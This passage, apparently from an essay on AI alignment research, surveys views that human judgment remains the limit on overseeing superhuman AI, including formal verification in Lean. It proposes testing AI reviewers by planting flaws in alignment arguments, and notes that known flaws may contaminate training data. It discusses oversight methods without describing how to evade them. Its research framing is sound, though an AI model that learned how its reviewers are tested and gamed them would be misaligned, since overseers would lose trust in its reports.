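Other writers expect human judgment to remain the limiting factor. *The Plan − 2025 Update* argues that people will still need enough understanding to distinguish "slop" from progress. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) supports using Lean to oversee AI because informal expert review won't keep up with increasingly superhuman arguments. But it doubts that people can hand over the job of knowing what they want.

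Researchers could measure part of what is disputed by planting flaws in alignment arguments and counting how many an AI reviewer finds. They would need new flaws, because Harms's explanation of the flaw in his formula, otherwise a natural first case, is online and may be in the models' training data. A good score would not resolve Wentworth's worry about Christiano's method, because every planted flaw is one that somebody already knew how to describe.
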